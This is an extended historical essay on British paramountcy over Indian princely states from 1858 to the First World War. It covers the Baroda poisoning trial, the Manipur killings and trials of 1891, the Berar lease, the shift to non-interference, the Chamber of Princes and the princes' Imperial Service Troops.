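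Malhar Rao protested that his relations with the British gave them no right to hold such an inquiry. Northbrook's reply, printed by the Indian States Committee, cited the treaties but added that Baroda's ruler depended on British troops, which Northbrook would not use "to protect any one in a course of wrong-doing". Northbrook was making, as Viceroy, much the same argument that Metcalfe had made at Hyderabad fifty years earlier.

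In July 1874 Northbrook told Malhar Rao to dismiss several ministers and gave him until the end of 1875 to reform his government. Malhar Rao chose Dadabhai Naoroji, the Bombay merchant who had petitioned for easier entry to the civil service, as his new chief minister. Northbrook already doubted Phayre's judgement but kept him on, since replacing him might have encouraged Malhar Rao to resist. Northbrook later admitted that Phayre had been inconsiderate to both Malhar Rao and Naoroji and had disobeyed his instructions, and that Bombay had not reported this until long afterwards.

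*The Baroda Crisis of 1873–77*, a study of the rivalry between British governments in India, warns historians against treating the Viceroy's government as the whole of British rule. Northbrook's complaint about Bombay supports this. Malhar Rao was supposed to satisfy the government in Calcutta, but the official judging his progress answered to Bombay and had already lost confidence in him.

On 2 November 1874 Malhar Rao asked the Viceroy to remove Phayre. By ThePrint's account, Phayre sent in a 174-point report on Baroda's failings the same day, and Naoroji decided to resign. Northbrook invited Phayre to step down. When he refused, Northbrook replaced him with Sir Lewis Pelly, who would report directly to the Government of India.

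### The poisoning charge and the trial

About a week after that exchange of complaints, before handing over to Pelly, Phayre drank his daily sherbet of pomelo juice and fell ill. Victorian Calendar (2011), a history blog, reports that the drink contained traces of arsenic and diamond dust. Phayre questioned the Residency servants, learned nothing useful and announced that the Gaekwar was responsible. The Government of India refused to accept this without evidence.

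In December the Bombay police obtained confessions from two of the servants, Raoji and Narsu, who said that Malhar Rao had personally told them to poison Phayre. Raoji confessed in return for a pardon, while Pelly told Narsu not to expect one. Bombay's chief law officer thought the evidence would be enough to convict Malhar Rao if it stood up to cross-examination. The government's lawyers in Calcutta thought it strong enough for a trial but doubted the witnesses' credibility and raised the possibility of a conspiracy against him.

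Northbrook questioned the head of the police investigation and found no reasonable ground for suspecting a conspiracy. He decided that no inquiry could be fair while Malhar Rao ruled. In January 1875 British troops entered Baroda, and Pelly arrested Malhar Rao and took over the government. Northbrook called the arrest "an act of war", carried out by superior force and "based upon no legal grounds". He knew that people distrusted his motives, so he announced that Baroda would return to Indian rule whatever the inquiry found.

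He appointed six commissioners to hear the case. Sir Richard Couch, the Chief Justice of Bengal, presided. The other British members were Meade and Philip Melvill, a former judge. The Indian members were Sindhia of Gwalior, the Maharaja of Jaipur, and Sir Dinkar Rao, who had been Sindhia's chief minister in 1857. Holkar of Indore supported the government's action but excused himself from serving. According to *The Native States of India*, the government described the alleged poisoning as a breach of the "condition of loyalty" on which it recognised the Gaekwar as ruler.

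The hearing opened on 23 February. Outlook India's *Not Their Land* notes that the commissioners heard the case in English, which neither Malhar Rao nor Dinkar Rao spoke easily. But Malhar Rao had a formidable English barrister, Serjeant Ballantine. He brought out that the servant who gave Phayre the juice had never received the bribe he claimed to have been offered. Ballantine argued that any of Malhar Rao's many enemies could have poisoned Phayre to frame Malhar Rao.

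The three British commissioners found Malhar Rao guilty, as Buckland records in *Dictionary of Indian Biography*, but the three Indian commissioners would not convict him.

Each side had reasons to lean as it did. The British members were hearing a case about an attack on a British official, and Meade had already reported against the accused in the first inquiry. Sindhia and Jaipur, as princes, had an interest in making it hard to convict one, but they also had a reason to please the government that had appointed them, because they depended on it. Their doubts resembled those the government's own lawyers had expressed before the trial. This suggests that the evidence was too weak for a safe conviction, though Malhar Rao may still have been guilty.

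The hearing was fairer than most British dealings with princes, since it was public and Malhar Rao's barrister could question the witnesses. But it could only harm him, because he would have lost his throne if convicted and he lost it anyway when the commissioners disagreed.

### The deposition of 1875

The government deposed Malhar Rao in a decree published on 23 April. It cited his "notorious misconduct", gross misgovernment and inability to carry out reforms. It also thought restoring him would harm his people and Baroda's relations with the British. It stated that it was not relying on the divided report or assuming that he had tried to poison Phayre.

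The Spectator's *News of the Week* objected that Northbrook had given Malhar Rao until 31 December 1875 to reform, so deposing him in April seemed a breach of faith. Northbrook could reply that Pelly had found no substantial progress when he arrived. But the British had arrested Malhar Rao less than six months into the period allowed, and he could not reform his government from confinement. Misrule was better proven, thanks to Meade's first inquiry, but the second commission had tried a different charge.

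The decree also excluded Malhar Rao's infant son, born five months after his parents' marriage. The government decided to let the previous Gaekwar's widow, whose complaints had helped bring about the first inquiry, adopt a boy it would choose from the ruling family. It chose Gopalrao, a twelve-year-old from a farming branch of the family, who became Sayaji Rao III and reigned until 1939.

### Coup and killings in Manipur

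Manipur was a small state between Assam and Burma. In September 1890 two younger brothers of its Maharaja, Surachandra, drove him from his palace. Another brother, Tikendrajit, who commanded the army as Senapati, had instigated the coup. Surachandra took refuge with Frank Grimwood, the British Political Agent (a post similar to Resident), and announced, against Grimwood's advice, that he would abdicate and go on a pilgrimage. In an official account in *Extracts on Nagas from 'Assam Administration Report'*, Grimwood's successor, Maxwell, writes that as soon as Surachandra reached British territory, he denied having abdicated and asked for help to recover his throne. By then the heir apparent, Kulachandra, had taken over.

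Grimwood thought Tikendrajit the most popular of the brothers and was content with the change. His superior, James Quinton, the Chief Commissioner of Assam, reported on 31 December that Manipur was tranquil and that its people generally accepted Kulachandra. The Government of India had known the facts since October but gave no opinion until 24 January 1891, when it proposed restoring Surachandra. Quinton objected strongly. On 21 February the government decided to recognise Kulachandra but remove Tikendrajit from the state.

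Sir William Harcourt, a leading Liberal, attacked this decision in a Commons debate in June, recorded in Hansard. He compared it to accepting the restoration of Charles II and then executing General Monk, who had made it possible. Sir John Gorst, the junior minister for India, answered that removing Tikendrajit was "entirely a political act" and not really a punishment. Tikendrajit was able, popular and independent, and had put a Maharaja on the throne without British permission. Gorst said governments had always preferred "docile and unpretending mediocrity". George Curzon, a future Viceroy, called this the most painful defence he had ever heard. Gorst's explanation was still more honest than the government's talk of treachery, since British officials had dealt with Tikendrajit for months as one of Manipur's rulers.

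Quinton reached Manipur on 22 March 1891 with about 400 Gurkha soldiers. He planned to announce the decision at a durbar, a formal assembly, and have Tikendrajit arrested there if he refused to surrender. Sir Richard Temple, an MP with long experience in India, thought it wrong to summon a man to a peaceful durbar and arrest him there. Gorst replied that this durbar was a kind of court, not a meeting of equals, and that Tikendrajit had known of the plan for days. If so, Quinton had not deceived him but had lost any chance of surprise.

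Tikendrajit pleaded illness and stayed away. Early on 24 March Quinton sent troops to his house, and they fought the Manipuris until evening, when both sides agreed to a truce. Quinton, Grimwood and three other officers then went to negotiate under a promise of safe conduct. The talks failed. A crowd attacked the five men as they left, and someone speared Grimwood to death. The Manipuris held the other four for two hours before the public executioner beheaded them. The remaining British force abandoned the Residency and retreated to Assam.

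The Indian States Committee's summary, written nearly forty years later, says that Quinton had gone to settle the disputes in Manipur and that he and four officers were treacherously seized and beheaded. It does not mention the planned arrest, and it mentions the attack on Tikendrajit's house only as part of his lawyers' case. The killings were a clear breach of a safe conduct, but the committee's account obscures how far British decisions led to the fighting.

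### The trials and the statement of 1891

The British sent an expedition and, on 19 April, declared that Kulachandra's authority had ended. According to The London Gazette, the guns captured in the palace included four that the British had given to the Maharaja. A special court of officers tried the princes, while Maxwell tried their ministers and soldiers. According to the Naga Database's *Extracts on Nagas from 'Assam Administration Report'*, the British hanged Tikendrajit and an elderly minister known as the Tangkhul General, along with two other men convicted at Manipur. They transported Kulachandra for life to the penal settlement at Port Blair, in the Andaman Islands.

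The Viceroy, Lord Lansdowne, refused to hear counsel for Tikendrajit and another prince while they were under sentence of death. Ministers told the Commons that Lansdowne was not acting as a court of appeal and that his government was "not tied by precedent, ordinance, or statute" in dealing with the princes (Hansard). Tikendrajit was publicly hanged on 13 August 1891, according to The Caravan.

The princes' lawyers had argued that Manipur was independent, so its rulers could not be guilty of waging war against the Queen, and that Tikendrajit had a right to defend his house. The Government of India answered in a resolution of 21 August, eight days after Tikendrajit's death. The government declared that "the principles of international law have no bearing" on its relations with the princely states, because British supremacy implied their subordination. It claimed an "unquestioned right" to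 remove anyone whose presence in a protected state seemed objectionable. It held that armed resistance to such an order was rebellion, and that self-defence no more excused it than it would excuse a man who fought a policeman carrying a warrant.

The comparison with a policeman is weak because Tikendrajit, unlike a man facing a magistrate's warrant, had no court in which to challenge an order of exile. Even Manipur's subordinate status was open to question. In 1852, when the Company's directors made themselves the Raja's "pledged protectors", they described a "very material alteration" in Manipur's position. In June 1891 an MP asked whether the India Office had any record that the Raja had accepted this change (Hansard). By the government's usual reasoning, decades of acquiescence would have been enough without such a record.

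The resolution also left princes worse off than either independent rulers or ordinary subjects, because they could not rely on international law or the courts. In the Tanjore case of 1859, the Privy Council had held that courts could not rule on dealings between sovereign powers. In 1891 the government said that international law did not apply to its dealings with the princes. Northbrook had called the arrest of Malhar Rao an act of war, but his successors treated armed resistance to a similar arrest as a crime.

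### Why Britain did not annex Manipur

Having conquered Manipur, the government now had to decide what to do with it. *Colonial policy and practice in Manipur* (Kamei, 2025) describes the debate. Lansdowne asked whether Manipur had rebelled against the Queen and, if so, whether her proclamation of 1858 still left the British a moral right to annex it. His council concluded that Manipur had rebelled and that the British had that right, but Lansdowne opposed using it. He knew that the Queen disliked further annexation and that annexing Manipur would affect the other princely states.

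Many British officials in India disagreed. Sir William Ward, Quinton's successor, consulted Maxwell and recommended annexing Manipur to protect British prestige and warn other states. He argued that the hill peoples, about a third of the population, would welcome annexation because the kings had oppressed them, and he saw no reason to expect it to lose money. Dalhousie had made similar claims about the welfare of the people of Nagpur. The government rejected Ward's proposal and told him to suggest a ruler.

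This was a severe test of the policy against annexation. The British had already conquered Manipur, its leaders had killed British officials, and the local administration wanted to keep it. On 21 August, the same day as the resolution on international law, the government proclaimed that the Queen had been "pleased to forego Her right to annex". The British preserved Manipur as a favour and expressly kept the right to annex a rebellious state.

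Ward offered two candidates, Surachandra's twelve-year-old son and Churachand, a five-year-old from another branch of the royal family. The government chose Churachand, partly because it expected him to be free of the former Maharaja's family. His sanad, which Kamei prints, made him Raja and let the throne pass to his descendants by primogeniture. But the British had to approve each succession, so the guarantee was less secure than Canning's adoption sanads.

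### The two cases compared

At Baroda the British removed a ruler whose misgovernment a commission had documented. In Manipur they had no such complaint against Kulachandra, and the crisis began when they decided to exile his most powerful brother. Deposition could protect a prince's subjects, as Northbrook claimed it did at Baroda, but in Manipur the British used it to enforce obedience.

Malhar Rao also received a far more careful hearing than Tikendrajit. His judges included two ruling princes, while Tikendrajit was tried by British officers. The charges partly explain the difference, since Phayre had survived and Quinton had been killed. Baroda was also a leading state, and other princes would watch closely how the British treated it. Malhar Rao lost his throne but lived until 1882, while Tikendrajit died within five months of the killings.

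The British annexed neither state but gained from both. Northbrook's new arrangement brought Baroda under Calcutta's direct supervision. In September 1881, before Sayaji Rao had received his full powers, the British and Baroda agreed to abolish the contingent that Malhar Rao had refused to let Bombay reorganise. The British fined Manipur 250,000 rupees and demanded a yearly tribute of 50,000. The fine exceeded the roughly 186,000 rupees in money and stamps held in the looted British treasury, but the British also had to cover the cost of the expedition. They disarmed the people and kept a Gurkha regiment in Manipur, which linked Assam to newly conquered Upper Burma.

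### Ruling through a child

Lee-Warner counted the guardianship of minor princes among the Crown's prerogatives, so giving a throne to a child also gave the British years of control over his government. This may have been their most valuable gain. At Baroda they exercised that control through an Indian minister, Sir Madhava Rao, who had earlier governed Travancore and ran Baroda from 1875 to 1881.

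In *The Power Behind the Throne*, Keen (2003) finds that the British made fundamental changes in many states while their princes were minors. They gave the princes a Western education and built up bureaucracies on the model of British India. But she argues that they neglected the princes once they grew up, and that able ministers often outmanoeuvred the British political officers. A prince's minority could therefore change a state permanently without giving the British lasting control.

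The British had much more direct control in Manipur. The Political Agent became Superintendent of the State, serving as its chief judge and head of its administration and police. The British introduced a yearly tax of two rupees on each house in the valley and three rupees in the hills, which Kamei considers too heavy for people unused to paying in money. They also opened Manipur to trade, and salt from Liverpool damaged the local salt industry.

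There is no proof that the British chose Churachand to prolong this control. Both of Ward's candidates were children, and the government had reason to avoid the former Maharaja's son. But by choosing the younger boy, it gained about seven extra years before the ruler came of age. On 29 April 1892 Maxwell read out the boy's sanad on the polo ground at Imphal, the capital, where the British had hanged Tikendrajit the previous August. British officers ran the state until 1907.

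## Interference and non-interference, 1858 to 1920

A prince safe from both revolt and annexation had less reason to govern well, as Lord Lytton's government complained when planning the return of Mysore. If he governed badly, the British shared the blame. Sir Thomas Munro, a Company administrator who later governed Madras, had seen part of this problem in 1817, when he warned Lord Hastings in a letter that a subsidiary force tended to make a state's government "weak and oppressive" (quoted in Keen).

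Successive viceroys differed in whether they supervised the princes closely, which required officials and caused resentment, or left them alone and tolerated some misrule.

### The means of interference

The mildest form of interference was advice. Many treaties obliged a ruler to follow it, and a political officer could press it harder if he heard complaints from the ruler's subjects. *British Policy towards the Indian States, 1905-1939* (Ashton, 1977) describes how Charles Bayley, the political agent at Bikaner in the 1890s, kept demanding reports on petitions from the Maharaja's subjects. When the young Maharaja, Ganga Singh, protested, Bayley replied that he and his superiors were the only judges of what his duties required.

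The British also pressed rulers to change their ministers, as they had at Hyderabad since 1804. The Company's directors later wanted to tell the Nizam that they could not remain "indifferent spectators of the disorder and misrule" there and might have to urge him to replace his minister.

The British had the most freedom to intervene in a state when its ruler was a child. They appointed a council of regency or put a British officer in charge, and usually began by fixing the land revenue. British tutors or the new colleges for princes' sons educated the young ruler. Sir Arthur Hirtzel, an India Office official, later called it "a matter of deliberate policy" to raise administrative standards during minorities. He conceded that the British had paid little attention to the states' traditions and perhaps not enough to their rights.

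The British gained other controls through agreements on railways, salt, coinage and jurisdiction. Main railway lines had to cross princely territory, and the British wanted their own law to apply along them. They taxed salt heavily in their provinces, so untaxed salt from a neighbouring state would have cost them revenue. In *The Native States of India*, Lee-Warner also lists currency, free trade and the trial of Europeans among the British interests that could justify interference.

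Ashton explains that these controls spread from state to state. When a new law in British India needed one state's co-operation, officials added a rule to their dealings with that state, then often applied it to others. The Chamber of Princes complained that technical departments made policy for the whole of India and expected the states "merely to record their acquiescence". The same government ran British India and managed the Crown's relations with the princes, so it was negotiating partly on its own behalf. A railway agreement stayed in force even if a new Resident stopped giving unwelcome advice.

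### From Mayo to Curzon

In 1867 the Viceroy, John Lawrence, wrote that it was better to guide a prince, and lead him when necessary, than to drive him. His successor, Lord Mayo (1869–72), demanded more. He told the princes that the British would judge them by their conduct towards their people, not by their gifts or retinues. "If we support you in your power we expect in return good government," he said. Rulers had given money, land and troops in return for protection. Mayo now asked for good government as well, a demand that Northbrook later enforced at Baroda.

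Most princes faced less interference. Keen finds that, except when a ruler was a minor or Curzon was in office, the government did not encourage political officers to do more than keep the peace between a ruler, his ministers and his bureaucracy. She cites the historian Ian Copland on the young officers' devotion to progress, so the restraint came from their superiors, who often accused them of meddling. The government needed the princes' loyalty and spent little on supervising them. Even in the early twentieth century, by Ashton's account, only about 180 officers handled foreign affairs and the states combined.

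London also resisted general rules. In 1879 Lord Lytton wanted to impose limits like those planned for Mysore on every prince who came of age. Lord Cranbrook, the Secretary of State, refused because this might look like an unwarranted revision of the treaties. He still encouraged Lytton to reform individual states along those lines when a legitimate opportunity arose.

Lord Curzon, Viceroy from 1899 to 1905, interfered more than any of his predecessors. One reason was the famine of 1899. According to the Indian States Committee, many states' administrations broke down temporarily, and the British took over relief operations to save lives and to stop starving people from wandering into British India.

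Curzon also believed in efficiency and had a low opinion of most princes, whom he described privately in 1900 as "unruly and ignorant". He tried to limit their trips abroad. His favourite was the new Sindhia of Gwalior, who personally inspected every department of his government and reminded Curzon of himself. Curzon supervised the princes closely because he wanted to preserve princely rule. He told the Queen that the states were essential to the durability of British rule, but that the princes were "killing the system" and their subjects would eventually beg for relief.

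### The lease of Berar

A prince's consent is hardest to judge in Curzon's agreement with the Nizam of Hyderabad over Berar. The British had held the territory since 1853 to pay for the Hyderabad Contingent, and Salar Jung had failed to recover it in the 1870s. The Nizam remained its sovereign, and the British paid him any surplus revenue. *Triveni Journal* compares the arrangement to a mortgage that he could redeem if his finances improved.

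Curzon wanted a permanent lease, but the Nizam, Mahbub Ali Khan, refused. Curzon reported the refusal in a telegram of 20 March 1902, printed in his *Telegraphic Correspondence with the Secretary of State for India* (1903). He planned to reopen the question in Hyderabad the next week and was already wondering how to "reconcile terminable lease with practical perpetuity of tenure".

*Mahbub Ali Pasha and Berar*, an article in the Hyderabad newspaper The Siasat Daily, reports that Curzon and his staff spent two days with the Nizam, who had only one adviser in the room. It says the Nizam gave way only once he was convinced that the British would never return Berar. The article is sympathetic to the Nizam and appeared long afterwards, but Curzon's telegrams confirm that the Nizam first refused and then changed his mind. In August Curzon told London that the Nizam had formally accepted a perpetual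 lease. The Nizam had added some requests, but he said they were not conditions and left the decision on them to the British.

The two sides signed on 5 November 1902. The Nizam was to receive 2.5 million rupees a year. Curzon reported only one change to the draft, a phrase reaffirming the Nizam's sovereignty over Berar. The Nizam had asked for it, and Curzon felt unable to refuse after what had happened at their meeting.

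In February 1903 an MP asked how the government had arrived at the annual payment and how much surplus the Nizam had received over the previous ten years (Hansard). A month later another MP asked about 14.1 million rupees of Berar loans and whether the Nizam would share in the interest relief Curzon had granted to princes who had borrowed during the famine. The Secretary of State replied that the concession did not alter the new financial settlement (Hansard).

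The Nizam gained a fixed rent in place of an uncertain surplus, and written confirmation of his sovereignty. But he could not bargain over the lease, because he had no way to take Berar back. If he had kept refusing, the British would have stayed anyway, and he had no court or other power to appeal to. His signature shows that he preferred the lease to continued occupation without one, which is much weaker than free consent.

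In the 1920s, the Nizam of Hyderabad asked Britain to return Berar. The Viceroy, Lord Reading, replied in March 1926 that no Indian ruler could justifiably claim to negotiate with the British government "on an equal footing". Reading meant this as a reason to reject the claim, but it also weakened the British case that the 1902 agreement with the Nizam's predecessor had been freely negotiated.

### Sovereigns or noblemen

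In 1903 Lee-Warner, by then a member of the Secretary of State's council, drafted a chapter on the states for the *Imperial Gazetteer* and often called their rulers sovereigns. Curzon objected in a minute of 29 February 1904 that the princes had already lost most of a sovereign's powers, and he expected them to become "an aristocracy of rank and prestige". The *Spectator* had made much the same prediction in 1861.

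Sir Denis Fitzpatrick, another member of the council, thought these ideas revolutionary. He asked where Britain's responsibility for the princes' actions would end if they became noblemen holding office under the Crown. The British could tolerate conduct in a sovereign that they could not tolerate in their own official. They would have to hear complaints from his subjects and eventually install a minister to govern for him, taking on work that the princes had spared them. Calling a prince sovereign therefore flattered him, but it also limited Britain's responsibility for his actions.

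Fitzpatrick also feared that the princes would notice the change and that it might provoke another revolt, as he believed Dalhousie's policy had. He thought British interference had already gone about as far as it could without ending Indian rule altogether.

The council's political committee agreed with him in June 1904, but the India Office did not tell Curzon because it wanted to avoid another quarrel. When an official in India assumed that London had approved the minute, Sir Arthur Godley, the senior civil servant at the India Office, replied that London did not favour turning the princes into "glorified" noblemen. London had thus rejected Curzon's theory more than a year before he left India.

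### Minto and the fear of nationalism

Lord Minto succeeded Curzon in November 1905. Curzon's partition of Bengal that year had inflamed a militant nationalist movement there and in western India. In a speech of January 1910, printed in *Speeches by H.E. the Earl of Minto*, Minto said that Japan's victories over Russia had also raised hopes across Asia. He said he had found "a mass of smothered political discontent" in India, much of it justified.

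Minto wanted allies against the nationalists, whose main organisation was the Indian National Congress. In May 1906 he suggested to John Morley, the Secretary of State, that a council of princes might be a "possible counterpoise to Congress aims". But Morley worried that the princes would pry into government secrets, and the Lieutenant-Governor of the Punjab feared that they would combine against the British. The rulers of Hyderabad, Mysore and Baroda did not want to sit with lesser princes. Minto eventually dropped the plan.

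Leaving the princes alone was an easier way to win them over. In 1907 Minto heard that Sindhia, the prince Curzon had most admired, thought the princes would have united to throw off Curzon's "tyranny" if it had continued. Ashton allows for some exaggeration. In March 1909 Harcourt Butler, Minto's Foreign Secretary, argued that the British faced a permanent opposition movement and had to "strengthen the position of the chiefs and attach them to our side".

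Minto announced the policy at Udaipur on 3 November 1909, describing it as "with rare exceptions, one of non-interference in the internal affairs of Native States". He opposed forcing British methods on the states, especially during minorities, and wanted reforms to come from the princes' own governments. He kept Mayo's bargain but meant to enforce it less often. He said that Britain's protection of the states made it partly responsible for the general soundness of their rule, and that it would not become "an indirect instrument of misrule". He also reserved control over railways, telegraphs and other imperial services.

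A month later an MP asked whether the Government of India would order its political agents to stop pressing British methods on the princes. The reply, recorded in Hansard, was that the Secretary of State knew of no need for such orders and would leave the matter to the Government of India. Butler did write new rules, under which political officers were not to come between a prince and his subjects, encourage petitions against him or inspect his administration without an invitation. They were to press for reform by personal persuasion, and the government would normally act openly only against misrule that violated "the elementary laws of civilization".

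Butler wanted "fat and good natured men in the States", but most of his officers were still used to Curzon's methods. He expected the real change to take a generation.

By 1924 restraint extended to quite small matters. The Government of India's *Manual of Instructions to Officers of the Political Department* (1924) told officers to estimate statistics themselves if a prince's government found it troublesome to supply the figures. The manual still included chapters on railways, finance and telegraphs.

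### Could practice change a treaty?

The princes were also becoming better at defending their rights. According to the Chamber of Princes, the previous generation had often given way out of courtesy or because they had little chance to learn what their rights were. Their heirs, whom the British had educated, set up modern administrations with officials who could study the old treaties. Ganga Singh of Bikaner, who had attended Mayo College, one of the princes' colleges, became their leading spokesman. He had his own grievance, because the British kept limits on his powers until 1907, although he had understood that the limits would last only two years.

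The princes found that the treaties did not mention many of the duties the British now expected of them. Lee-Warner answered that these duties had five sources: the royal prerogative, Acts of Parliament, natural justice, direct agreement and usage. On his theory, even a complete collection of treaties and sanads could not list all of a prince's duties.

The Government of India had argued similarly in 1877 that "documentary claims may be set aside by overt acts". By this reasoning, if one side followed a practice for a long time and the other accepted it, the practice showed the real relation between them. In principle this could bind the British too. The argument also protected the many states without treaties, because their rights depended largely on what the British had previously allowed.

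Several leading princes replied in a 1919 note that the treaties were "the sole test" of their rights. They denied that delay, the passage of time or "the growth of any practice in which the Princes had no voice" could alter a treaty.

The weak point in the British theory was the claim that princes had accepted these practices. A prince who objected had to complain to the government that wanted the change, so his silence may have meant only that he expected to lose. Robert Holland, acting head of the department that dealt with the states, partly conceded the weakness in September 1919. He said the British had not always sought the princes' consent, and that the resulting body of usage was "to some extent arbitrary", though well meant.

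The princes' theory also had practical difficulties, since a treaty of 1818 could not settle where a railway should run or whose courts should try a theft on a train. But these gaps justified negotiating new terms or accepting an independent judge, not letting one party decide. In 1918 the princes asked for impartial arbitration. Reading's letter of 1926 allowed for a court of arbitration in some cases, but the court would only advise the government, which would still decide.

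### From wartime conferences to the Chamber of Princes

In December 1915 Sindhia complained to the Viceroy, Lord Hardinge, about the British administration of states whose rulers were minors. Sindhia accepted that British officers had removed old abuses and improved the states' finances, but thought they had weakened the people's attachment to their customs and their ruler. In February 1916 a committee of three rulers and three British officials recommended that a prince, once he had full powers, be free to cancel any measure introduced during his minority.

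Bayley, Ganga Singh's old political agent and now a member of the Secretary of State's council, protested that a young ruler could undo a revenue settlement, often the most important reform made during a ruler's minority. Austen Chamberlain, the Secretary of State, agreed that the sovereign's honour was at stake in the treaties, but insisted that the paramount power must control how the relationship developed. His ruling of April 1917 forced the Government of India to remove the clause. That year the government made a different concession by relaxing its rule on successions and announcing that a direct natural heir would succeed as a matter of course.

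By then the princes' war effort had made the British keener to satisfy them. Political reform in British India also gave the princes a new reason to worry. In August 1917 Edwin Montagu, Chamberlain's successor, announced that Britain's aim was responsible government for India. Chamberlain had already warned Ganga Singh that a more representative Government of India would claim far more control over the states. Elected Indian politicians who replaced British officials might not feel bound by those officials' promises of restraint.

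In their 1918 report, Montagu and Lord Chelmsford, the Viceroy, promised that reform would not impair rights the princes held by treaty, sanad "or by established practice". They proposed a chamber of princes, arbitration, a commission of inquiry before the British removed a ruler's powers, and a written code of political practice.

When a committee met in September 1919 to begin work on the code, the Maharaja of Alwar wanted it to define the two sides' positions first, which would have required the British to state the limits of paramountcy. Sir George Lowndes, the government's legal member, preferred to examine disputed practices one at a time. The committee took up 23 and settled four that year. None of the four involved the British claim to decide when a ruler had governed badly. They concerned princes' tours abroad, the taking of evidence in the states for British Indian criminal courts,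 telephone lines, and princes' purchases of houses in British India.

The Chamber of Princes opened on 8 February 1921 with seats for 108 rulers in their own right and 12 representatives of another 127 states. The Chamber could only advise. The rulers of Hyderabad, Mysore, Baroda and several other large states refused to take part. The Nizam of Hyderabad objected that a sovereign should deal directly with the British government, without other states intervening. Even so, the British had dropped their policy of keeping the princes apart, and the princes could now compare grievances openly.

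### How much changed in the states

Depositions do not appear to have become much rarer under Minto's policy. Ashton names eleven rulers, including the Gaekwar of Baroda, whom the British deposed between 1867 and 1902, or about three a decade. The Indian States Committee counted three who lost their powers in the ten years before its 1929 report. The comparison is rough, because Ashton's list leaves out Manipur and losing one's powers did not always mean being deposed.

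Everyday supervision changed more, though later than the speeches suggest. Keen's evidence shows that many adult princes had little supervision even before Curzon, so Minto was partly returning to earlier practice. Ashton thinks non-interference was only slowly taking hold by 1921, but that the princes of Bikaner, Alwar and Patiala, among others, were already benefiting from it by the end of the First World War. They took complaints about minor slights straight to London, where Montagu listened sympathetically. Chelmsford was less impressed. The Maharaja of Patiala had constantly accused his political agent of interfering, but asked for him back after the agent went on leave.

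Ashton argues that the princes' subjects suffered from this freedom, because standards of government fell rapidly in the 1920s and 1930s. The Indian States Committee, however, reported that the British had actively interfered in the administration of individual states in only eighteen cases in ten years, and called this "no bad record". But its chairman, Butler, had written the rules of non-interference, and some of the princes themselves told him that the British should have stepped in sooner in some of those cases.

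## Soldiers and money from the princes

For about thirty years after the rebellion, British officials were more anxious to limit the princes' armies than to use them. This suggests that Britain did not at first keep the princes on their thrones for their soldiers. By the First World War, the princes were sending Britain both soldiers and money, including those who asked for less interference in 1916 and 1918.

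### Limits on the princes' armies

Most of the larger states owed Britain military help by treaty. Beatson's *A History of the Imperial Service Troops of Native States* (1903) reprints the clauses. In 1803 the ruler of Alwar promised his whole army against any enemy of the Company. In 1818 the ruler of Jodhpur promised 1,500 horsemen, and the ruler of Bikaner agreed to send troops on request, "according to his means".

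After 1857 the British could still call on the troops the princes had promised, but they did not trust these soldiers. They generally barred the larger states from fortifying posts in the interior, making guns and ammunition, or enlisting men from other states. They reasoned that Britain already protected each ruler from invasion and revolt, so he needed troops only for police work, ceremony and service with the British. Many of the armies were also in poor condition. In 1889 Alwar had 272 guns but only 443 artillerymen, fewer than two per gun.

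### The scheme of 1888

In March 1885 Russian troops defeated an Afghan force at Panjdeh, on Afghanistan's ill-defined northern border, and Britain and Russia came close to war. Princes all over India offered their resources. The crisis passed, but in 1887 the Nizam of Hyderabad offered a large sum for the defence of the frontier, and other princes did the same. According to Beatson, Inspector-General of the troops he described, the government saw a chance to "settle the question of the native armies". It sent an officer, Major Melliss, to study the states' forces, and a committee that included the Commander-in-Chief drew up a plan for the Punjab.

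Lord Dufferin, the Viceroy, announced the scheme at Patiala in November 1888. He declined the princes' money and instead asked those who had good fighting men to train part of their armies to serve beside British troops. He promised not to ask for a larger force than a state could afford. These units became the Imperial Service Troops.

Each prince recruited and paid his own men, who stayed in his state until the British needed them. The British supplied rifles and carbines, lent Indian drill instructors and sent British officers to inspect the troops. By 1903 there were about twenty of these inspecting officers, some based in British territory and others in towns inside the states, such as Jammu, Gilgit and Gwalior. Indians commanded nearly all the units, though the units served under British generals on campaign.

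The troops therefore differed from the subsidiary forces and from contingents like the one that mutinied at Gwalior, all of which had British officers. They also differed from the rest of a prince's army, which received no British weapons or training. Alwar had nearly 6,000 soldiers and offered 600 cavalry and 1,050 infantry for the scheme. The rest remained purely the Maharaja's.

Dufferin's plan reduced the old danger from the princes' armies but did not remove it. The British now knew exactly how strong each prince's best troops were, and they gave his infantry the Snider, a rifle that British infantry had begun to replace in the 1870s.

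The scheme's cost to British India is harder to establish. In 1902 an MP asked for an official report on the troops, including an estimate of how much they added to Indian military spending. The Secretary of State agreed to provide everything except the estimate (Hansard 1902).

### Numbers and service before 1914

Officials expected 15,000 men from the Punjab, Kashmir and Rajputana, and about 25,000 once other states joined. By Beatson's figures, the states initially promised 9,135 cavalry and 8,950 infantry, but by 1902 they had only 6,707 cavalry and 7,141 infantry. Some had converted their horsemen into sappers (military engineers) or transport units. Others were short of money, and Jodhpur's second cavalry regiment, for instance, had 326 men instead of 600.

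Twenty-three states maintained 15,434 fighting men and 2,187 transport men in 1903. Kashmir supplied about a fifth of the fighting men, while Hyderabad, which had far more people, supplied 808. By 1914 the total had risen to between 20,000 and 22,500, depending on the count.

Kashmir's troops were the most useful because they were already on the frontier. In 1891 they made up most of the force that subdued Hunza and Nagar, two small mountain states beyond Gilgit. In 1895 Kashmiri gunners and sappers joined a column that marched 220 miles, over a snowbound pass more than 12,000 feet high, to relieve the fort at Chitral. The garrison inside also included Kashmiri riflemen. Gwalior and Jaipur sent transport trains to supply a larger British force approaching from the south.

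When the frontier tribes rose in 1897, the British used several more Imperial Service units. The 544 men from Patiala fought briefly and then spent months guarding posts and convoys. Their general reported that the Imperial Service Troops had "proved their fitness to fight in the first line". His praise appears in an official history by the man responsible for the troops, so the general's use of them in the same way as regular Indian soldiers is better evidence of their fitness.

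In 1900 Alwar, Bikaner, Jodhpur and Maler Kotla sent units to China, where an international force was suppressing the Boxer rising. Alwar's infantry reached Tientsin on 13 October, two months after foreign troops relieved the besieged legations in Peking. The states also supplied about 1,200 horses for the war in South Africa, though the British paid four of the states for theirs.

### The First World War

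On 9 September 1914 a minister read the Commons a telegram from the Viceroy, Lord Hardinge, which Hansard (1914) prints in full. All twenty-seven states with Imperial Service Troops had offered them, and Hardinge had accepted contingents from twelve. Several princes were paying for a hospital ship, and the Maharaja of Rewa had offered his troops, his treasury and his private jewellery. Sir Pertab Singh, the seventy-year-old regent of Jodhpur, insisted on going to the war and took the sixteen-year-old Maharaja with him. Bonar Law, the Conservative leader, wanted the message circulated throughout the Empire, and another MP suggested sending a copy to the Kaiser.

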